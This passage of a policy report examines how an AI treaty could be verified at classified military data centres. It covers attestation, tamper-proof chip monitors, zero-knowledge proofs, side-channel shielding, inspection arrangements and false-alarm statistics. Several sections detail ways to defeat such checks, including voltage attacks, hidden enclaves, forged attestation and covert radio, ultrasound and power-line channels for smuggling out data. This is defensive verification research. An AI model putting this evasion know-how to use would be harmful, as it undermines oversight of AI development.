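Many commercial processors already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. This feature seems suited to a classified site. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how the protected area can give an outsider evidence of what it is running, a process called attestation.

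When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. It then signs a report of the fingerprints with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with those of an approved program. The data stay encrypted whenever they leave the protected area. Nvidia's H100 has a mode that works this way, and companies including Apple and Google have designed private AI services around similar features. Inspectors at a classified site could in principle confirm that an approved monitoring program was running, without seeing the data it processed.

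However, manufacturers designed these features mainly to stop software attacks. A treaty host owns the chips and can open the servers, attach probes to the wires between processor and memory, or disturb the power supply. Researchers have extracted keys by changing a processor's voltage until it made errors, and have also exploited the shortcuts that processors take to save time.

The manufacturer is another weakness. Anyone with access to its signing keys could forge a report for any software without having the chip. If a US military site ran on Nvidia chips, China would have to believe that the US government could not obtain an American company's keys. American inspectors would have the same doubt about Chinese chips at a Chinese site.

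A genuine report can also leave things out. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which warned about settings that change a program's behaviour but are not part of its fingerprint. More seriously for a treaty, each report covers only one protected area. The host could start another on the same chip, hidden from the first, and use it for a different model. In Gloria Z's example, a site with 10,000 chips that diverted 1 per cent of its capacity in this way could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in roughly 100 days. Attestation would therefore need a separate check that accounted for the whole chip. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem.

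### Tamper-resistant enclosures

A purpose-built device could remove some of these weaknesses. The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) puts a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor monitors the chip's work and can issue verifiable statements about it. Some versions could also block prohibited work.

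Aarne and Petrie think commercial security designs would probably be too weak for this purpose, because companies release chips quickly and plan for less capable attackers. Publishing the design would help, but experts could still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals develop a new design together and make each other justify every choice.

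If rivals cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The mechanism that compares the outputs would still need a protective enclosure, so each bloc could build an enclosure, with one placed inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which they consider tolerable.

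Even if the design were perfect, devices could be compromised in the factory. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers from each bloc, independent testing, and the random assignment of finished devices to buyers. Inspectors would also examine a random sample in detail, perhaps one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. But a cheater needs only about 200 H100s to complete a banned run in two months, and if only 200 devices were compromised, the chance of catching one would fall to 18 per cent. Examining one device in 100 would raise it to 87 per cent.

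A military host might also object that a device that shuts down when it detects tampering could be shut down by a hidden command. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit flaws in a rival's security processor to restrict the rival's chips, and an armed force could hardly accept that risk for machines it would need in a war. A version that only reported on the chip's work would be easier to accept, but its tamper response could still be used to disable the chip. The proposal also does little for chips already in service, unless engineers can add the devices to them.

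### Zero-knowledge proofs of computation

Cryptography can keep the inspecting side's equipment away from readable secrets. In a zero-knowledge proof of computation, the host publishes a fingerprint of its data and proves that an agreed program, run on that data, gives a stated result. The inspecting side checks the proof without seeing the data. For example, a host could prove that an approved model produced the answer in a sealed record, while keeping both the question and the answer secret.

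Producing the proof is slow. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Running at half its maximum speed, the same chip would complete the pass itself in about a third of a second, so the proof takes more than 2,000 times as long. Proving time grows more slowly than model size. If the trend in zkLLM's measurements continued, a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long per proof.

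Random sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. One A100 could produce about 108 such proofs a day. As calculated for the sealed audits, 930 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a banned run concealed by false records at a site with 10,000 chips. If each check needed one proof, a single A100 could finish them in about nine days. For a model 100 times larger, the checks would take one A100 nearly three months, or ten A100s about nine days.

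These proofs still have technical gaps. AI chips round their results at each step, but the proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact rounding inside a proof for a large model. Most proof systems also require the host to publish the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers, although researchers have removed that requirement for some image-recognition networks. Proofs about declared work also cannot reveal work that the host never declared, so the inspecting side would still need network taps and would have to trust them.

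Zero-knowledge proofs may be unable to answer some questions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that depend on something outside the computation, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory test. It proves that no method can keep the secret for every check of this type, even if the checker may take much longer than the original computation. The argument uses a table with a row of test results for each possible secret. The honest party claims to know a row that passes every test. A cheat could pick any row and pretend that it passes, and the checker can expose the cheat only by looking up the real results in that row. A checker that reliably catches cheats must therefore also look up the honest party's row, which reveals the secret.

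A treaty would raise questions of this kind. Deciding whether a classified program counts as prohibited AI research may take expert judgement, and the expert would have to see the program. Chiesa and colleagues show that secrecy becomes possible again if whoever answers the questions signs each answer. The host can then prove that it holds signed answers that together show compliance. The signer could be a person or a secure chip, but both sides must trust it, the host because it sees the questions and the inspecting side because it could sign false answers.

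Encryption that is secure today might not stay secure for decades, a concern reinforced by the discovery of new attacks in late 2026. A host therefore has good reason to keep its longest-lived secrets inside the site, even when they are encrypted.

### Optical parts and duplicate computers

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building a complex chip that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only the trace elements mixed into the silicon. The layout stays the same, and the change would be very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. A side that dismantled random copies of such a chip could therefore find nothing wrong. Network taps have the same weakness, because they need a sophisticated processor to turn pulses of light into digital data.

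Cankaya proposes instead that each side rely only on its own computers, and that both rely on a few parts too simple to hide a computer. These include the glass splitters in the audit design and the data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. In Cankaya's version, the sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. An optical component between them blocks returning light. The host also watches the line through a splitter and would see any light going the wrong way. Inspectors could take such parts to a laboratory at short notice if spares were ready to replace them.

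Two computers, one from each side, can replace a single trusted one, as in the sealed audit room. Their outputs are compared, so a saboteur would have to corrupt both in the same way to avoid detection. This protection fails if the computers share a flaw, so they need different suppliers and mostly different software. Aircraft, railway and spacecraft systems already compare computer outputs to catch faults, though the usual concern there is breakdown, not sabotage.

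Each side still needs a computer that it can trust, which is difficult when the machine must be fast enough to rerun a large AI model. Cankaya suggests dividing the work between a fast AI chip and a small computer. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the result that the host declared, then compares the chip's answer with that result. A sabotaged chip therefore could not just repeat the declared result. The small computer can be very simple. TrustGuard, a research prototype that checks a processor's work before releasing its output, needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

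This approach relies on trust in guards, cameras and inspections rather than trust in chips. Cankaya assumes that both sides continuously monitor who enters the site and what they touch, because nobody can yet make hardware that reliably reveals all tampering by a capable state. This is probably a good trade for a classified site, because armed forces know how to guard a room and inspect a cable, and they can start before anyone has worked out how to audit a chip.

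### Shielding against radio, sound and power signals

Secure sites use shielding to protect against eavesdroppers, under standards that the NSA codenamed TEMPEST. The same shielding could stop a host from sending results out by routes that bypass the network taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the possible routes and the defences against them.

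| Route | Rate of data transfer | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 100,000 bits a second through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosures and radio noise |
| Ultrasound in air | 180,000 bits a second over 6 metres | Metal sheets and acoustic noise |
| Vibration in solid metal | 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps and vibration mounts |
| Power cables | 1,000 bits a second using software alone; millions with hidden hardware | Filters and electrical noise |
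| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands of bits a second (estimate) | An earthed tank into which the water falls through air |

All these defences work by making the signal weaker or the background noise stronger. The maximum rate at which a route can carry data is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies available, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. To limit a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. A metal enclosure weakens the signal, and a jammer inside it adds noise. The inspecting side knows the pattern of its own noise, so its sensors can subtract it and check for a hidden transmission. The host cannot do this because it does not know the pattern.

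MIRI aims to limit hidden traffic to a few thousand bits a second, because blocking it completely would be much more expensive. At 5,000 bits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8-bit form would take more than three years. The defences would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, excluding guards and inspections, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the equipment inside. The survey took three weeks, and nobody has yet built the full set of defences and tested it against attack.

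The host needs much tighter limits to protect its secrets. At 5,000 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about a twentieth of a second. The sealed audit room needs the strictest shielding because it contains the inspecting side's own programmable computers. Cankaya notes that the room might be only three racks in size, which would make this shielding practical.

Both sides could build on a classified site's existing shielding, but inspectors could not accept it as it is. According to MIRI, commercial TEMPEST filters typically let low frequencies through. A group of eight racks might have 64 power cables, and someone who deliberately used those frequencies could send between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits a second through them in total. Adding noise to the cables would remove most of that capacity.

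Inspectors can test an enclosure by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring what escapes. The host may dislike this, since the results would show a rival where the shielding is weakest. The host would also have reason to fear the inspecting side's sensors, because a spy would want to install a sensitive antenna beside secret computers. In Cankaya's design, these sensors can therefore send the inspecting side only an alarm, and both sides check that the sensors behave as agreed.

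## Who inspects, who sees the results, and what happens in doubt

Even when both sides trust the equipment, people have to install it, receive its reports and decide what to do about a bad one. At a classified site, who employs these people affects how much the host will let them see and whether other governments will believe them.

### Whose inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared who does the inspecting in a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the members inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, because mutual inspections are hard to coordinate among so many states. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

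An AI treaty would aim for global membership, but at a classified site the doubts that matter most are those rivals have about each other. Panda and McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, whereas arms control verification checks that governments keep their promises to each other. A military data centre needs the arms control kind, and the rival will want evidence it can judge for itself.

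| Inspectors | What the host exposes | Who is likely to believe them | Intelligence risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Everything they notice goes to the rival | The rival's government | Some are probably intelligence officers |
| International staff | Depends on what their employer passes on | Most members | Governments may plant or recruit staff |
| Third countries | Another government learns the secrets and may tell an ally | Both rivals, if both trust the country | Both rivals may put pressure on them |
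| Mixed team | Depends on who sees what | Both rivals and most members | Members can watch one another |

Reciprocity offers some protection against a rival's inspectors, because a state that abuses its visits can expect the same treatment at home. An international staff would reassure more governments, but the CIA's use of UNSCOM in Iraq showed that a national intelligence service can exploit an international inspectorate. Good inspectors would also be hard to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, so it loses experienced staff. An inspector on modest pay who knows the inside of a secret data centre and will soon need another job is an obvious target for recruitment by a foreign intelligence service.

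The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rivals may struggle to find a third party they all trust, and gives this as a reason to build checks into hardware. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for example, each side nominated two of the four countries on the supervising commission. The American-led command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstruction and spying, and ended the commission's inspections in South Korea in 1956.

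Mixed arrangements have a better record. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, while the IAEA draws its own conclusions. At a classified data centre, a mixed team could divide the work by what each person needs to see. An engineer from the rival state could examine the monitoring equipment before it is installed, while it holds no secrets. An international staff member approved by the host could then look behind the covers in the data hall. The rival would have checked the equipment itself but would have to rely on the international inspector's account of the building.

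### Who receives the results

Neutral inspectors offer little protection if their unfiltered results go to the American and Chinese governments, as in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues include this rule because they expect each government to insist on its own analysis. Other states could learn some of the contents too, because the draft's American–Chinese Executive Council can invite other treaty members to its discussions and give them sensitive information. The head of the Technical Body can also release details from its tests of AI models, even to the public, if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

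These clauses conflict with the draft's promise to protect state secrets, but the conflict largely disappears if the Technical Body never holds them. A sealed monitor that reports only "yes" or "no" can safely send its unfiltered report to both governments. The underlying readings would stay at the site, in a safe with one lock for each side.

A treaty could set storage rules for each type of record. It might let both governments keep the verdicts indefinitely, but require the site to wipe detailed readings after 90 days unless someone has disputed a result. Inspectors' notes could stay sealed until the final report, then be destroyed while both sides watch. The host should be able to extend any deadline, since old readings might clear it of a later accusation.

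Such rules are only credible for data that never leaves the site. Both sides can watch a drive being shredded, but nobody can prove that a foreign ministry has deleted its last copy of a file. For information that does leave, Scher and colleagues mention a rule from intelligence sharing that the recipient may not pass a secret on without permission from the agency that supplied it. They suggest it for checks on AI research, but it could also forbid a rival from showing inspection results to its allies without permission.

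### The agencies' double role

The agencies with the most to lose from inspections would also supply much of the evidence that prompts them. The NSA, for example, sets security standards for classified American networks and intercepts foreign communications. The MIRI draft relies on such agencies to use national technical means to look for violations, and a division of the Technical Body would collect what they found.

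An agency that reports suspicious sites and also runs classified data centres has a conflict of interest. If it reports a site in China, China may respond by asking to inspect one of the agency's own data centres, so the agency has a reason to keep quiet about weak evidence. A government could reduce this conflict by letting an office that runs no classified sites decide whether to report.

Earlier treaties protected national technical means by forbidding states to interfere with them or hide from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two states. The MIRI draft would apply both rules to many states, and its definition of national technical means includes cyber capabilities. Read literally, the draft could oblige a military to tolerate a rival's hacking of its data centres, as long as the hacking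 was consistent with international law.

The ban on concealment is also hard to apply to a classified hall, because the shielding around it blocks signals that a rival's sensors might use. The American–Soviet agreements of 1972 had a similar ban but did not require changes to existing construction practices. An AI treaty could likewise exempt normal shielding. It could also confirm that hosts may defend their networks.

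### Evidence that nobody can show

A government that accuses another of breaking the treaty may give the treaty body little more than an address, because sharing its evidence could reveal how it got it. If its agent inside a military laboratory reports that 500 chips in a certain basement are training a banned model, and the government shows this report to the treaty body, the host may work out who had access to the basement. Sharing an intercepted message is just as risky, because the host will change its codes once it knows that someone can read them.

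The IAEA had this difficulty in 2008, when it was questioning Iran about documents that pointed to past work on a nuclear warhead. The governments that supplied the documents had not authorised the agency to give Iran copies of many of them, and Iran called the material fabricated. In 1993, by contrast, the United States let the IAEA's board see satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board then backed a special inspection, which North Korea refused.

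An accuser can partly protect its source by naming several sites when it suspects only one. But the MIRI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year. If every request added four decoy sites to the suspected one, the 20 inspections would cover only four real suspicions.

The host also has reason to dislike secret evidence, because an accuser could invent evidence to get into a building it wanted to see. For sensitive tests of monitoring systems, Daley proposes a panel of experts who have security clearances or whom both sides trust. The panel would publish its conclusions and their range of uncertainty but keep the methods secret. A similar panel could examine an accusation and report only whether the evidence justified a visit.

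### Refusing an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless a large majority of the OPCW's council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft instead requires its council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own classified site. Once the council agrees, the inspection takes place at 24 hours' notice, with inspectors whom both sides have approved.

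Scher and colleagues designed the council to reflect the actual power of the two countries, and a great power might refuse inspectors whatever the rules. The chemical treaty gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But in the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president deny an inspection of any facility if the inspection may threaten national security, even though doing so would break the treaty.

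Blocking an inspection under the MIRI draft could lead to an attack on the data centre. Article XII allows states to take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a suspected superintelligence project. They need credible evidence and must normally try milder measures first, but the council reviews the action only afterwards.

A safer treaty would let inspections proceed unless every council member objected. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings on trade disputes this way. The treaty could also set an automatic penalty for refusal, such as keeping the building's AI chips switched off until the host agreed to a visit.

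### From a failed check to a finding

Many disputes would probably begin with an ambiguous reading. Suppose a sealed monitor at a military site with 1,000 AI chips reports that the site exceeded its permitted amount of AI computing one week. The MIRI draft sets a deadline for the host's reply and lists the possible penalties, but leaves most of the steps between them open. A treaty could fill them in as follows:

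1. The rival notifies the host, the head of the Technical Body and the council. The host must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The chemical treaty allows ten.
2. Both sides inspect the seals, then run the stored readings through a spare monitor. If the results differ, engineers take the first monitor apart.
3. If the second result is also bad, the host discloses a little more, such as when the job started and how many chips it used.
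4. If doubt remains, the sealed audit room examines the job's records and reports whether the job was training.
5. Inspectors visit the site, and one person whom the host has approved reads a description of the job on a screen there.
6. The Technical Body reports to the council, which decides whether there was a violation.

The host reveals more at each step, so it has a reason to settle the matter early. It should also be free to offer a different proof that answers the same question.

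The draft's deadlines are too long for a large site. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions, 1,000 chips could complete 43 per cent of a banned run in the five days allowed for an explanation. With 10,000 chips, the run would finish in 28 hours, before the host had to acknowledge the complaint. A treaty would need a temporary measure that took effect sooner. Cutting power to the chips would work, but a rival might trigger false alarms to disable a military's computers in a crisis. Disconnecting the fast links between servers would obstruct most large training runs while leaving the chips available for other work.

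Besides violation and compliance, the council would need a third finding, "unresolved", for cases it could not settle. A host might have lost a log, or refused a disclosure that would have exposed an unrelated secret. The council could not treat all such cases as violations without punishing honest hosts, or as compliance without rewarding dishonest hosts that lost logs deliberately. An "unresolved" finding could lead to extra monitoring for a fixed period, and repeated unresolved cases at one site could count as a failure.

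The draft lets the council order more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions, but only after it finds a violation. If the accused country is the United States or China, that finding seems to need its consent. The OPCW excludes the accuser and the accused from voting, but doing so on a two-member council would leave nobody to vote. An expert panel could at least publish a technical finding, and each government could decide how to respond.

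### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce more false alarms than real ones if violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, a treaty covers 100 classified sites, each checked monthly, and violations occur in two of the year's 1,200 site-months. The monitor catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of site-months without a violation.

The chance that an alarm is real is

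P = dv / [dv + f(1 − v)]

where v is the share of checks in which there is a violation, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| | Checks a year | Alarms after one test | Still flagged after a second, independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| No violation | 1,198 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Share of alarms that are real | | 14% | 94% |

After one test, about six out of seven alarms are false. A government that treated each alarm as proof would accuse 12 innocent hosts a year. If it waited for a second test to confirm the alarm, it would make a false accusation about once every eight years. But the detection rate would fall from 95 to 90 per cent, because a violation would have to raise an alarm in both tests.

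A second test helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. If a weapons simulation has the same power cycle as AI training, a second power meter will raise the same false alarm as the first. A counter of low-precision operations, or an audit of the records, would be a better second test. The first response to an alarm should reveal as little as possible, since most hosts that set one off would have done nothing wrong.

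### How much doubt is acceptable

Statistics can show how often a monitor will be wrong, but governments have to decide what error rate to accept. A ban on all nuclear tests required on-site inspections because seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven, down from an earlier request for about 20. As Daley points out, both the Soviet three and the American seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

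Inspectors who chose sites at random would probably have missed a secret test whether they made three visits a year or seven. Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test. Three visits would find the test 6 per cent of the time and seven would find it 14 per cent. Good intelligence about where to look would have mattered far more than four extra visits. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, and the nuclear powers went on to conduct more than a thousand.

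Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which finds that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, but politicians choose among them. One dispute was over cavity decoupling, which means muffling a test by exploding the weapon in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the practical difficulties and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same argument about AI, with some opponents presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the treaty.

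Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, offered a more practical standard when the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988. He considered verification effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. By this standard, speed can matter more than certainty. At a site with 10,000 chips, a monitor with an 80 per cent chance of catching a banned run on its first day could be more useful than an audit certain to find it a month later.

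Scher and colleagues would allow much less doubt. They argue that a breakout to superintelligence cannot "happen even once", because one such system would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If five groups tried to cheat and each had only a 5 per cent chance of going undetected, there would still be a 23 per cent chance that at least one did.

Even if the danger justifies a strict treaty, it does not follow that every check must be nearly perfect. The draft's ban starts below the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, so a single missed run just above the limit would be unlikely to produce superintelligence. A cheater would probably need a far larger run or many smaller ones. If each of ten runs had an even chance of escaping detection, the chance of all ten escaping would be about 1 in 1,000. The safety margin between the limit and a dangerous run will shrink as training methods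 improve, and it does not protect against research that existing models do through inference.

Panda and McKeon advise against designing verification around the worst case. They consider domestic and international politics the main historical obstacle to strong nuclear verification, and expect the same for AI. A government that rejects any treaty that leaves some doubt will have no inspections, and so will know even less about its rival's classified sites.

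### Joint trials

Rivals can reduce the technical part of the disagreement by testing equipment together before they negotiate. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States exploded a nuclear device at its test site in Nevada in August, and the Soviet Union exploded one at its site at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Each time, the other side's scientists measured the yield. The experiment helped to bring the Threshold Test Ban Treaty into force.

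An AI version could use an unclassified military computer. The host would run a mixture of simulations, inference and training, and the other side's monitors would try to identify the training. A separate team would plant false secrets in the data and try to recover them from the monitors' output. Daley recommends testing what such systems detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. Daley also recommends agreeing on threat models in advance and having independent groups repeat the work.

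The trials would have to be fairly long. A monitor would have to go without an alarm through 299 test periods in which no violation occurred to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent. If each period lasted a week, testing on ten machines at once would take about 30 weeks.

The Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976, is a slower model. Over two decades, its members developed and tested methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their work shows that technical cooperation can begin long before a political agreement, but Daley warns that AI is advancing too fast for a 20-year programme. He proposes short rounds of testing that researchers can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or separate national ones.

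Panda and McKeon likewise urge experts to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They recommend settling definitions and mechanics, assembling technical advisers, and creating an exchange for verification experts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. An AI treaty could start with commercial data centres and unclassified military machines while governments negotiate the rules for classified sites.

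Washington and Beijing have created places to discuss such trials. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The incident channel could carry the first notice of a disputed result, but none of these is an inspection agreement.

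*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It concludes that practical arrangements need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Experts still disagree widely about whether verification hardware suitable for use between states can be built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

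Intelligence agencies should take part in the trials from the beginning. Otherwise they may not raise objections until a treaty is close, as American agencies did in 1987. An agency that had spent a year trying to extract secrets from a monitor would be better able to judge whether to accept it.
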